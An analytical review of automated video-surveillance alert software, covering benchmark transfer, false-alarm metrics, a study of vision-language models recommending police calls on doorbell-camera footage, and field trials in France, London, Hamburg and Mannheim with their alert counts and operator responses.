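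Detectors that learn from normal footage alone can fail when they are used in a new place. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a simple detector that stores normal frames and scores each new frame by its distance from the most similar stored ones. Across four older collections of campus and walkway video, its average AUC was 70.4% when the stored frames came from the same collection as the test footage, but 49.9%, no better than guessing, when they came from a different one. Of the image models tested, DINOv2 scored highest when the collections matched and lowest when they differed. This is probably because almost everything in a new place differs from the stored frames, so harmless scenes score as high as events.

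Rashidi's count of false alarms treats each wrongly flagged frame as a separate alarm, at ten frames a second, which no real product would do. At a threshold that catches 90% of abnormal frames, the median is 26,406 false alarms an hour, even when the detector is not moved to a new collection. This means the detector flagged about 73% of harmless frames, which would make it useless however alarms were counted. More advanced detectors would do better. The drop between collections mainly shows how much accuracy is lost when a detector is moved without recording new normal footage, a step that Mumcu and colleagues recommend for each camera.

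Recent methods have reduced the need for that step. VIDE compares each clip with written descriptions of normal and abnormal activity, using pretrained models that link images and text. Normal clips often resemble the abnormal descriptions, which causes false positives. VIDE therefore estimates what is normal in a particular video from the clips with the lowest initial anomaly scores, and shifts its reference point partly towards them. Nguetche and colleagues chose the settings for each benchmark using only the other two, and the results still match or beat those of most trained detectors, which is real progress on transfer between benchmarks. However, the method has to process a whole video before it settles the score of any clip, which is impossible with a continuous live feed, so the results apply more to searching recordings than to live alerts.

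### Counting events and limiting false alarms

Operators respond to incidents, each of which spans many frames. A detector whose score keeps crossing the alert threshold during a single fight can have a good AUC and still send a burst of separate alerts. In *From Frames to Events*, Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore joined flagged frames into events. They counted a detected event as correct only if the time it shared with a real event was at least 20% of the total time the two covered together. Three detectors that analyse body poses had AUCs of 62% to 64% on the NWPUC dataset, and fewer than 10% of the events they reported were correct.

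These detectors were weak by any measure, so the result does not show that a model with an AUC of 90% would fail as badly. The overlap rule is also strict for judging alerts. If a fight lasts a minute and the software flags five seconds of it, that counts as a false detection, even though an operator who opened the alert would see the fight.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the ActEV evaluations, part of the TRECVID series on video analysis, to measure how many activities a system missed when it was allowed only a limited amount of false alarms. On a NIST leaderboard that used hidden test video, a more forgiving rule counted an activity as detected if the system caught at least one second of it, according to *MEVA* (2020), which describes the video collection. Nine teams had entered by November 2020. *MEVA* calls the collection very difficult compared with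 related ones.

NIST changed how it counted false alarms several times. In 2018 it counted separate alarms. For 2019, *TRECVID 2019* (2020) describes a time-based measure, which covered systems that wrongly reported an activity for up to 20% of the time it was absent, or 4.8 hours a day on a camera that runs continuously. *TRECVID 2020* (2021) explains that counting alarms makes sense if a reviewer's work grows with the number of detections, and counting time makes sense if it grows with the length of video to review. The first condition fits a control room better, because an operator can often dismiss a long false alert as quickly as a short one.

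By 2022 NIST had returned to counting alarms. *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) reports that systems were scored on the share of activities they missed at 0.1 false alarms a minute. That rate equals 144 false alarms per camera per day for each activity. The 2020 list had 35 activities. A system watching for all of them at the 2022 rate would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day on one camera, or one every 17 seconds.

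Such a limit makes sense for searching recorded video. *Argus++* (2022), which describes one of the participating systems, explains that NIST's measures assumed human reviewers would inspect the highest-scoring detections. An investigator looking for a particular event can work down a ranked list and stop when it turns up, but an operator who receives live alerts has no ranked list to work through.

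Even long recordings can give a misleading base rate. *A Day on Campus* (Mantini, Li and Shah, 2020) presents 24 hours of video from a single camera, which is much closer to real use than a set of clips from the web. The video has 721 labeled events of 25 types, about 30 an hour. A detector could have respectable precision on events that common, but the result would not apply to guns or assaults, which are much rarer.

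### Asking a model whether to call the police

Vision-language models can recommend a response to an event as well as report it. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested this with 928 videos from Amazon Ring home cameras, which residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had shared on Ring's neighbourhood app. Each video showed one person. Paid annotators recorded what the person was doing, and 39% of the videos showed an actual or attempted theft or break-in. The researchers gave up to ten frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether somebody should call the police, and repeated each prompt three times.

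When the video showed no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about 80% of the time, and the researchers excluded those refusals, so its figure is based on a small part of the data. The models seldom labelled a video as showing a crime. Gemini never did, yet it recommended calling the police in nearly half of all cases.

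If 20 people a day came to a front door and none committed a crime, Gemini would recommend calling the police about eight times a day at this rate. That may overstate the problem for ordinary visits, since residents had chosen to share these videos and many of the harmless ones may have looked odd to them. The prompt also described the person as "unfamiliar", which could have made the models more cautious. All three models were much more likely to recommend calling the police when the video was filmed at night, even after the researchers adjusted for what the person was doing.

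On videos without a crime, none of the models recommended calling the police at significantly different rates in mainly white and mainly minority neighbourhoods. On videos with a crime, Gemini recommended it more often in mainly white neighbourhoods (64.7% of the time, against 51.8%). But after Jain and colleagues adjusted for the activity, the time of day and other characteristics of the person and the area, both GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police as the share of white residents rose. They found no such bias against people with darker skin. The neighbourhood bias surprised them because the prompts did not mention the neighbourhood, so the models could have inferred it only from the pictures.

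In neighbourhoods with mostly minority residents, Claude recommended calling the police for 45.4% of videos with a crime and 45.1% of videos without one, so its recommendations gave almost no information about whether a crime had occurred. In mainly white neighbourhoods the figures were 47.9% and 41.9%, which is only slightly better. Recommendations can therefore be less informative in one place than in another, even when the rates of false recommendations are similar.

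These three models are now several generations old, and newer methods rank surveillance video much better. In the comparison by Nguetche and colleagues, the early vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 has an AUC of 72.8% on UCF-Crime, while ASK-HINT, which asks a pretrained model questions about specific actions, reaches 89.8%. Another recent method, NOVA, gained more from improved written descriptions of normal and abnormal activity than from adjusting to each video. Its developers had tailored the instructions for writing those descriptions to each benchmark. Specific questions seem to help, and "should the police be called?" is a very general one. Benschop and colleagues measured lower false-positive rates on the simpler task of spotting fights than Gemini and Claude had on the police question, but these rates are still far too high for a camera that runs all day. With one-minute clips, even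 the better model's 8.5% would mean about 120 false alerts per camera per day.

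## The French trial around the 2024 Olympics

In 2024 four French organisations ran detection software on working cameras, and an official committee published how many alerts were false and how staff responded. Three quarters of the Paris metro's alerts during the Olympics were correct, which looks much better than the benchmark results would suggest, but its staff saw a reason to act on fewer than one in a hundred alerts.

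### What the law allowed

A law of 19 May 2023 permitted software to analyse images from public security cameras in real time, as an experiment ending on 31 March 2025. Prefects, the state's local representatives, could authorise it for up to a month at a time, and only to protect sporting, leisure or cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could be used at the venue, around it and on the public transport serving it.

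A decree listed eight events that the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles moving against the permitted direction
- people or vehicles in a closed or sensitive zone (intrusion)
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

The law banned facial recognition and all other biometric identification. An alert could identify only the event, and nobody could base a prosecution or any other decision about an individual on the alert alone. The government also excluded software that keeps learning from the footage it analyses. Any improvement during the trial therefore had to come from better settings or camera positions, or from a supplier's update.

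The interior ministry chose the suppliers centrally, after the national testing laboratory had tried five products on video made for the tests. Wintics came first for the Paris region and for public transport, and Videtics for a group of regions that included the Riviera. A third company won the rest of the country, but nobody used its product. The ministry had meant to spread the work among several companies, but almost all the users were in the Paris region. The Paris police prefecture, SNCF and RATP all tested Wintics, and only the city of Cannes tested Videtics. The results therefore mostly concern Wintics's product as it was in 2024.

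Between April and December, the four users ran the software at 33 events, in about 70 places. It analysed 300 video streams each for SNCF and RATP, up to 190 cameras for the prefecture and 17 for Cannes. The trial cost about €886,000, according to the Comité d'évaluation.

### The counts

The table gives the figures the users reported to the committee and the precision calculated from them. A dash means there is no figure.

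| User and period | Event | Alerts | False | Precision | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
| | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 168 | 38% | 21 |
| | Crowd density | 5 | 0 | 100% | – |
| SNCF, whole trial | Intrusion | 893 | 233 | 74% | – |
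| | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 33% | – |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 90% | – |
| | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 100% | – |
| | Fire | 7 | 3 | 57% | – |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 100% | – |
| | All four events | 431 | 45 | 90% | 55 |
| Cannes, film festival | All events | 37,194 | – | – | None of the 25,639 that staff handled |

RATP received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, of which 1,569 were correct and 14 were relevant. If only those 14 count as correct, the precision of the alerts falls from 75% to 0.7%. The figures differ so much because intrusions, which include every maintenance worker on the track, are common, while incidents that need a response are rare.

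The number of false alerts was also low in absolute terms. RATP had 516 in 20 days on 300 streams, or about one per stream every 12 days. The estimate from UCF-Crime for a recent anomaly detector was 47 per camera per day. But RATP's software had an easier task, because it only had to detect a person inside a zone that staff had drawn, a bag with nobody beside it or too many people in one place, rather than recognise an event such as a robbery.

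At the Cannes festival in May, the software raised about 170 alerts per camera per day. One municipal police officer at a time was on duty to handle them, day and night, and a new alert arrived every 30 seconds on average. Staff did not handle 11,555 alerts, nearly a third of the total. None of the alerts they did handle required an officer on the scene. The city did not publish how many alerts were false. Some were certainly correct, such as those for people in closed zones, who were all security staff of the festival hall.

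SNCF's figures for the Games are not quite consistent. It reported 989 alerts, including 714 for intrusion, and said more than 80% were correct. Because 168 alerts for abandoned objects were false, that rate would require at least 685 correct intrusion alerts during the Olympics, but SNCF counted only 660 in the whole trial. The 80% may refer to intrusion alerts alone. The figure for the whole trial, in which about a quarter of intrusion alerts were false, is probably more reliable.

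The last column also needs care, because users defined "relevant" differently. For SNCF, the 21 relevant objects were those that deserved a check. Another 81 alerts were technically correct but concerned cleaning equipment. At the prefecture, the 55 useful alerts were those that led the control room to act. Yet the committee credited the software with only one police intervention in a situation officers would otherwise have missed, an intrusion at the Olympic site of Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF intervened three times during the Olympics, each time for an intrusion, once during the Paralympics for an abandoned object, and three times in earlier tests. The committee called the total extremely low for the money and equipment involved.

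### What set off the false alerts

The software had the most trouble with abandoned objects. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts for objects during the Olympics, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from reflections, puddles and changes in the light. At the Gare du Nord, workers brought in extra furniture for the Games after the supplier had set up the cameras, and the software mistook it for luggage. It also failed to detect bag owners who were sitting down, whose clothes matched the floor or wall, or whose legs were hidden behind their bags.

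The committee considered it more serious that the software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. Someone who spends every day in the same corridor could trigger an alert daily.

Perspective was the main cause of false intrusion alerts, because it can make a passenger on the platform appear to be on the track. The software also had trouble at first following the outline of a train, so people getting on and off seemed to be walking in the closed zone. Shadows and reflections caused further errors. In the crowd-movement tests, SNCF found that people who happened to be walking the same way, in no hurry, could look like a crowd surge.

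Both products detected fires and falls poorly. They mistook car lights, flashing beacons, illuminated signs and the glare from fountains at sunrise and sunset for flames. In Cannes, the software mistook a pavement for a fallen person. Even a perfect outline of a body would not have prevented false alerts, because people also lie or sit on the ground by choice.

Many of these errors depended more on the site than on the type of event. The users had set up the cameras in fine weather, and when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics, they had to switch some of them off for a while. Results were better in enclosed corridors than outdoors, and when the camera was close. Mounting a camera high protects it from theft and vandalism but makes people look small and shows them from an awkward angle. If somebody knocks a camera or a technician moves it during maintenance, the detection zone no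 longer covers the right part of the scene, and false alerts and missed events increase until staff redraw it. Some temporary cameras sent their video over the mobile network, which could not always carry enough images per second for the software to work properly.

The laboratory tests, run before the ministry chose the suppliers, had not predicted these difficulties. The committee noted that results on real sites generally differed from the test results, for much the same reasons that detectors lose accuracy when they move from one benchmark to another.

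### Recalibration in Cannes

Cannes had only four days to set up its cameras before the film festival, because an interior ministry representative had to be present. In that test, outstretched arms set off the gun detector. The city used the software again in the second half of 2024, at the NRJ Music Awards, the Nice–Cannes marathon and the Christmas market.

This time staff and Videtics chose cameras that were fixed, mounted lower and sharp enough for the software. They also raised the alert threshold to reduce the workload, a change that managers and officers both called decisive. Officers got an electronic log for recording their decisions and several screens, so they could do other work between alerts. The supplier put somebody on call, and the national police appointed an officer who already knew the city to supervise the setup.

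At the Christmas market, the software detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, which it had failed to do in May. It also detected children's toy pistols and still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for guns. One weapon alert there led to the only on-scene check at the four Cannes events. Municipal police went to the funfair and found a blunt katana, a prize from a stall. The software had wrongly identified it as a gun, but the officers had good reason to check.

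The trial went less smoothly at the marathon and the awards. At the marathon, the rule for direction of movement was set backwards, and Videtics corrected it only after the race. At the awards, poor coordination with the organisers left some detection zones in the wrong places.

The committee argues convincingly that taking time over setup matters, and everyone involved in Cannes agreed. It is harder to establish how much the detector improved, because the city published no count of true and false alerts for the later events. A higher threshold reduces the number of alerts whether or not the software gets better at recognising guns, and it can also make the software miss real guns. At the Christmas market, the system ran only from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m., which would have reduced the workload by itself.

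### What the counts leave out

The users hardly measured how many events the software missed, although the committee asked them several times to check at least a sample of the video. The committee would also have liked staff to test the software by deliberately leaving a bag or walking into a closed zone.

The few checks that took place provide little evidence of how often the software missed incidents. SNCF reviewed the incidents reported to its command post and found none that the software should have detected but did not. When a crowd built up at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July, none of the cameras set to measure density had a view of it, so the software could not have detected it or helped protect the passengers. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software flagged two police patrols that had entered the closed zone. The prefecture checked whether any others had entered undetected only when the committee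 asked, and found that none had.

High thresholds make some of the results look better than they are. Several users set the density detector to react only to groups of more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, which explains why there were no density alerts during the Cannes festival. SNCF's perfect precision for density is based on only five alerts.

Each user also defined a correct alert differently, so the table does not reliably show which had the better system. The prefecture compiled no statistics for the Olympics because, it said, its officers were not yet familiar with the software. Its figures come from the Paralympics, by which time it had trained about 20 more operators.

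The exceptional number of police, soldiers, security staff and volunteers also affected the results, because they would have spotted most incidents without the software. At one stadium, the prefecture had pointed a camera at a side entrance that police officers were already guarding. The committee concluded that the software was less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary events, although Parliament had used the Olympics to justify the experiment. It found the software valuable at Vaires-sur-Marne, where the closed zone lay on a large uninhabited island without permanent patrols. Operators there could send up a drone to check an alert, and officers on bicycles could reach the spot quickly. SNCF left the software off in stations that already had plenty of staff and in those where nobody could have arrived in time to act on an alert.

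The low number of interventions therefore understates how useful the software might be on a quiet night with few guards. RATP halved the time its staff took to arrive after an alert, which would help in a real emergency. Whether that benefit would justify the false alerts depends on how often such emergencies occur, which a trial held amid thousands of police could not show.

### What staff did with the alerts

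In June 2024, shortly before the Games, the human rights commission CNCDH warned of automation bias. It expected officers to follow the system's alerts more than check them, and asked the authorities to find ways to protect the officers' independence.

RATP's operators, by contrast, passed on to the security command post only 14 of the 1,569 correct alerts (0.9%) during the Olympics and 7 of 472 during the Paralympics. If they had passed on every correct alert, the command post would have received about a hundred calls a day during the Olympics. The committee also mentions 62 cases referred to the command post, apparently over the whole trial. Staff went to the scene in a few of them.

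This is good evidence that people do not act on every alert, and it counts against applying the commission's prediction to control rooms in general. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because most of these alerts were easy to dismiss. An operator who sees a cleaner beside a bucket has no reason to defer to the software. The bias would be more likely to matter if an operator had a few seconds to decide whether a dark object in someone's hand was a gun, and only Cannes tested gun detection.

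The operators passed on 14 alerts, the same number that RATP listed as relevant, so "relevant" may simply mean "passed on". If so, we can't tell from the figures whether an operator overlooked something important or believed a false alert. RATP attributed the gap between correct and forwarded alerts to the many security teams already in its stations. An operator may have sensibly dismissed an alert because colleagues were nearby, but we can't infer much from that about how the same person would respond alone at night.

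The operators also knew they were taking part in an experiment, and members of the committee visited them at work. SNCF's eleven participants, eight of them operators, were all volunteers. SNCF gave them four hours of training on the software, privacy and computer security, and a two-hour session on ethics that the rules did not require. Most control rooms would probably offer less training once the software became routine.

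No one has examined the opposite form of over-trust, in which an operator relaxes because the software has raised no alert. Detecting it would have required counting the missed events and comparing how carefully operators watched with and without the software.

The committee quoted the commission's warning and said it attached great importance to human autonomy. The law already contained a principle of "human primacy", which allows the software to run only under its users' supervision. The committee regarded the alerts as an aid to decisions and attributed the small number of interventions partly to the instruction that operators check an alert wherever necessary. It also found that staff generally had high expectations of the software and considerable trust in it. That trust evidently did not lead them to act on the alerts, so a survey of their attitudes would have predicted their actions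 poorly.

One SNCF case shows how human control can make the software's role harder to trace. After an alert about a person in a closed tunnel, an operator checked the live picture, saw the offence and sent a security team. The official report names the operator but does not mention the software, because the operator had observed the offence. Anyone who used such reports to estimate how often police act on machine alerts would miss this case.

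RATP wanted the software to highlight the cause of an alert for its operators, and SNCF did not. The software could do this during setup but not in live use. The committee thought highlighting would help staff understand why a false alert had occurred. The Cannes police leaned towards SNCF's view and stressed that officers should search actively. Both positions are reasonable, because an operator who cannot find the cause may dismiss a real incident, while one who sees a box drawn around an umbrella may be more inclined to see a gun. Nobody compared the two displays on the same alerts, which would have helped to settle the matter.

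### The Senate's verdict and the law since then

Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) reviewed the trial for the Senate's law committee in *Rapport d'information*. According to the Senate's summary, the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the scheme permanent or abandoning it. The senators saw arguments for a longer trial, partly because all four users had praised the technology and the evaluation committee had found no infringement of civil liberties. A speaker in the law committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, also thought no definitive conclusion was possible and blamed the rushed timetable.

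The evidence supports the senators' reading. The trial showed that intrusion and density detection can produce mostly correct alerts, but abandoned-object detection in a busy station did not. The trial could not show whether the software prevents harm. The users' praise deserves some weight because they had worked with the software, but it does not make up for the missing measurements.

Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through a law on transport security. On 24 April 2025, the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on procedural grounds because it had no connection with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, noted in a submission to the Council. Parliament later renewed the scheme until 2027 in connection with the 2030 Winter Olympics.

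The current rules come from RIPOST, a 2026 security law that the Constitutional Council mostly upheld that summer. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that article 50 extends the trial to 2030. The article also allows the software around buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. An authorisation can now last three months, and prefects can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The group expects this to make the surveillance almost permanent in practice. The two houses dropped an amendment to legalise similar software in shops during their final negotiations.

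The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026), an opinion on the bill from the government's legal adviser, noted that governments tend to introduce restrictions on liberty for exceptional circumstances and later make them permanent or extend them step by step. The camera experiment has followed a similar course, expanding from the Olympics to any sufficiently exposed building, although Parliament still calls it an experiment.

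The longer authorisations may improve results by giving operators more time to adjust their cameras. Cannes did better when it had more time, and the committee thought tests of only a few days were too short. But a permanent site has many more uneventful hours than a concert, so a smaller share of its alerts is likely to require staff to act. Measuring this would require counts that the first trial lacked, especially of missed events. In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net wrote that it was still unclear which companies would supply the software and whether the evaluation committee would continue its work.

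## Trials in London, Hamburg and Mannheim

London, Hamburg and Mannheim have also tried alert software on working cameras. They published fewer counts than the French users did, and some of their figures can easily make the software look better than it is.

### Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) ran its trial at Willesden Green, a small Underground station, from October 2022 to September 2023. The main source is TfL's *Smart Stations*, an internal review from the end of the trial. Staff and specialists narrowed 77 possible uses to 11, with about 30 triggers among them. Some triggers were objects, such as a wheelchair or a weapon. Others depended on time, such as standing beyond the yellow line for more than 30 seconds or sitting on a bench for more than ten minutes. TfL based some of these limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on the network. The software used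 no facial recognition, which London's police use separately.

In a year the system raised more than 44,000 alerts. About 25,000 were for later analysis only, mostly of fare evasion. The other 19,000 went to station supervisors in real time, about 55 a day, on a tablet beside their office computer. The counts for some of the triggers were:

| Trigger | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | more than 26,000 |
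| Person passing a closed gate or platform end | about 7,000 |
| Standing beyond the yellow line | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench | 1,953 |
| Bicycles and e-scooters | 644 |
| Stranded passengers | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Weapons | 6 |

These figures include simulations, in which staff acted out each event at the station to train and test the software. The six weapon alerts probably all came from tests in which a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun through the closed station, since TfL reports no real ones.

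TfL had wanted to detect aggression but lacked the training data, so it used raised arms as a substitute. No workplace violence was reported at the station during the trial, so the 66 alerts cannot be used to judge whether the software would have caught an attack on staff. TfL also saw that an employee who felt threatened and could not use the radio could raise both arms to alert the supervisor. This use is more promising because the employee would be raising their arms as a deliberate signal.

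The fare-evasion software looked for people following someone else through a gate, so alerts rose during school travel hours, when children followed their parents through. TfL fixed this by setting the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. The software could not distinguish an unfolded folding bicycle from an ordinary one, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and TfL switched off both the bicycle and scooter alerts after several months. Direct sunlight and shadows across the benches also caused problems for the station's analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old.

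TfL also disabled the litter alert, even though it was very accurate. It frustrated staff with a stream of alerts about newspapers and paper cups, which the cleaners would have collected on their normal rounds. Similarly, TfL stopped monitoring one platform gate because the software detected the driver every time a train terminated at the station. The French evaluators would have called both kinds of alert operational false positives.

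### What the supervisors did, and the 1% figure

TfL had agreed with the trade unions that using the system would be voluntary. Twenty-five supervisors and managers tried it. Some used it on every shift, some worked at the station so rarely that they forgot their login details, and a few did not want it. Night staff asked that, while the station was closed, TfL turn off every alert except the one for a person on the track, because they already knew who was in the building.

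Supervisors acknowledged just over 60% of the alerts sent to them, and the figure fell in the later months. They acknowledged only 36% of alerts from the safeguarding triggers, which included the yellow line and the benches. Some may have looked at an alert without pressing the button to acknowledge it, but there is no sign in these figures that staff followed the software uncritically. Supervisors responded to more than 300 alerts by making an extra announcement asking passengers to stand back from the yellow line, and other alerts led staff to go and help people who had entered closed areas or the track.

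When supervisors acknowledged an alert, they could mark it as valid and needing action, valid but needing no action, or invalid. TfL reports that they marked only 1% as invalid. This is the closest figure the trial has to a measure of precision, and a reader could take it to mean that 99% of alerts were correct.

The other counts make the 1% figure hard to believe. One per cent of the acknowledged alerts is a little over 100, and 1% of all the alerts sent to staff is about 190. But staff acknowledged 63% of the 720 alerts for crime and antisocial behaviour, which must include nearly 380 for bicycles and scooters, and TfL says those triggers produced "high numbers of false alerts". Either supervisors marked most of them as valid, perhaps because there was a bicycle in the picture, or the 1% leaves them out. Alerts that nobody answered within an hour were closed automatically, so nobody judged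 them. TfL did not publish how many alerts needed action, which would have been a more useful figure.

TfL's engineers watched hours of recordings to find fare evaders the software had missed, and retrained it on those cases. The number of alerts then rose sharply. The review does not give the share of fare evaders the software missed before or after the retraining.

After six months, TfL extended the trial by another six to concentrate on fare evasion. The system had originally blurred every face, but TfL removed the blurring from images of suspected fare evaders so that inspectors could link repeated offences. Station staff filed too few reports to build a case against anyone. The review leaves open whether TfL should install the system elsewhere. If TfL does, the review recommends considering modern digital cameras and making the system a standard part of supervisors' equipment, to raise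 the response rate. Making the system compulsory would produce more acknowledgements, but staff might acknowledge alerts such as those for litter without acting on them.

### People as stick figures

Police in Mannheim and Hamburg have been testing software from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute for image analysis. In the April 2024 issue of the civil-rights journal CILIP, Tabea Louis and Johannes Ebenau describe how it works. The software replaces each person in the picture with a stick figure, marks key points on it and tracks how the parts of the body move. It compares these movements with its training examples, first to classify them as suspicious or not and then to estimate the probability of particular activities, such as a kick or a punch. Unusual clothing, awkward camera angles and overlapping bodies in a crowd often cause errors.

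Markus Müller, who leads the project for Fraunhofer, defended the method before a committee of Berlin's parliament on 1 June 2026. According to the verbatim record, Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73* (2026), he said that a stick figure has no identity, sex, skin colour or religion. That should remove some sources of bias, but it also removes much of what a human observer uses to tell play from violence, such as the ball when a child kicks a football.

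The sources differ on what the software is meant to detect. In June 2023 Hamburg's government listed lying, falling, staggering, kicking, hitting, pushing, jostling, and aggressive or defensive postures. Müller told the committee that the developers train it only on kicking, hitting and choking, and dismissed "atypical movement" as a term nobody could define. The list may have become shorter in the meantime. The difference matters a great deal for false alerts, because people lie down or stagger in public far more often than they choke each other, particularly in places where homeless people spend their days.

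### Mannheim's missing count

Mannheim's project began in December 2018. In 2023, members of the state parliament asked how many relevant incidents the software had detected each month (Mayr, Bückner and colleagues, 2023, *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss*). The state's interior ministry had no figure. It replied that the system did raise alerts, but that the developers used them only to improve the software and nobody logged them in a standard form.

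The ministry reported that Mannheim's cameras revealed 552 incidents between January and October 2023, and that police intervened immediately in 334 of them. But human observers found those incidents by watching the screens, as they would have done without the software. In the same reply, the ministry called the results of the overall system very reliable and robust, but said there was no experience yet of using the software in live operation. Without a log of alerts, its claim about reliability is only an opinion.

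Progress was slow partly because no public training data was available. In 2020 the project filmed 136 scripted scenes to use instead, but preparing them for the software took longer than planned. The pandemic caused further delay. The ministry extended the project to November 2026 and promised an evaluation, with academic involvement, at the beginning of 2027, more than eight years after the project began.

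The ministry also said that products on the market were already good at detecting objects and people but could not yet reliably recognise body movements. The French results support this, since detectors for closed zones and crowd density did much better than the one for falls. Mannheim is trying to recognise movements, which is harder, so slow progress is understandable, but counting the errors is also more important.

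### Eleven incidents in Hamburg

Hamburg tested whether the software Fraunhofer had trained in Mannheim would work without further training at Hansaplatz, a square near Hamburg's main railway station. Euro Security's *Police work of the future* (2023) announced the start in July 2023, with four cameras, and the test ended three months later. When the software detected a suspicious movement, it gave a signal and played the live picture on a separate monitor, with nothing highlighted. A police officer then decided what to do.

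According to the published results, the software identified eleven incidents relevant to the police, including one dangerous assault. Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*, a news-agency report, quotes an interior ministry spokesperson as saying that the added value "can be considered a given". Readers cannot judge that claim without knowing how many alerts the software produced in total.

Two witnesses at the Berlin hearing gave approximate totals. Philipp Knopp, a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology who studied the Hamburg test, cited one suspected crime, eleven police-relevant incidents and more than 1,000 alerts irrelevant to criminal law. Knopp said the Hamburg police, who collected these numbers, did not consider them very valid. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that often criticises surveillance, put the total at 1,400 alerts.

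By Marx's figure, 11 of the 1,400 alerts in Hamburg were relevant, or 0.8%, almost the same as the 0.7% at the Paris metro. Most of the metro's irrelevant alerts, however, were technically correct. Nobody has published how many of Hamburg's other 1,389 alerts showed a real kick or punch that turned out to be harmless, and how many were plain mistakes. Because 11 is a small number, an identical test could have produced anything from about 5 to 20 relevant incidents by chance alone.

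The workload was modest. Fourteen hundred alerts in three months is about 15 a day, or four per camera, though the rate was higher during monitoring hours because the police watch the square only at certain times on certain days. At ten seconds per alert, officers would have spent about four hours in total, or 21 minutes for each relevant incident. That time was well spent if they would otherwise have missed the assault, but the software added little if they would have noticed most of the incidents on their ordinary screens. The published results don't show which is true, or how many fights the software missed.

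HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024), the annual report of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, says that in a large number of cases the police could not work out why the software had raised an alert. The officer saw no danger in the picture, but nobody could say for certain whether the detection was wrong. The commissioner concluded that this clearly limited how far the evaluation could be trusted, and described the system as at most a useful assistant. Nothing in the findings suggested that movements caused by physical disabilities accounted for a substantial share of the errors, but Knopp said in 2026 that there was still no information about the risk to disabled people.

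Hamburg continued with a two-year follow-on project, planning to add cameras and cover more squares near the station. OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, covers Hansaplatz and nearby Hachmannplatz. Its summary states that the software detected a dangerous assault and enabled the police to intervene in time, but it gives no total of alerts. Detecting the assault may be a real success, but software that raises many alerts a day at places known for violence will probably catch an assault eventually, even with poor precision.

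### Hugs, chokeholds and the Berlin hearing

Berlin plans to use behaviour detection in high-crime areas, starting with Kottbusser Tor and Warschauer Brücke, and, in a separate project, to guard public buildings. At the hearing, Knopp listed situations that had set off the software in Hamburg: hugs that looked like choking, children kicking footballs, people with prams, people lying on the ground and, apparently, people sitting with their legs dangling. Knopp opposed taking the software's benefits for granted, but the examples came from interviews with people including senior police officers, so they are more than a critic's speculation. They do not show how often each error occurred. Knopp's team had asked to observe the officers who handle the alerts, but the police refused.

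Marx argued that such errors are unavoidable because no sensor can measure aggression or criminal intent. Press reports had suggested that Berlin would accept up to a quarter of its alerts being false. Marx imagined a square with 100,000 passers-by and between 100 and 1,000 real incidents a day, and said that research on real footage was far from achieving the false-positive rate required. To stay within Berlin's reported limit with 100 incidents a day, all detected, the software could raise only 33 false alerts a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.03%. But 100 incidents a day would be an extraordinary amount of violence. With one incident a day, the limit would be one false alert every three days, while Hamburg's four cameras produced about 15 a day.

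Müller replied that the software decides nothing. He compared its alerts to a tap on the shoulder from a colleague on patrol or an emergency call from the public, and said the police already dismiss tens of thousands of mistaken calls. He said the software cannot prevent the first punch, but by directing a patrol to the spot within a minute or two, it might stop a fight before somebody is kicked in the head. These points are sensible, and the comparison with emergency calls is good as long as officers treat the alerts with as much doubt as they do the calls.

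The witnesses disagreed about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Marx warned of it, but Müller said that Mannheim's experience clearly proved the opposite, because officers would not put up with constant trips to places where nothing was happening, and an operator who sent a patrol to every alert would hardly last a day in the job. His argument is plausible for patrols, but it does not rule out a subtler effect in which an officer who has just received an alert for choking looks at an ambiguous embrace and sees an attack. Müller gave no figures, and Mannheim kept no standard log of its alerts until at least the end of 2023.

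The evidence best fits Knopp's view that officers working with the first generation of software know it makes many mistakes and treat it accordingly, but that their attitude could change as it improves, so somebody should follow how they use it over several years. Schabacher and Spallinger (2025), in *Human Activity Recognition*, likewise observe that people increasingly regard AI systems themselves as making decisions and intervening. If so, later officers may behave differently from the sceptical officers of 2023.

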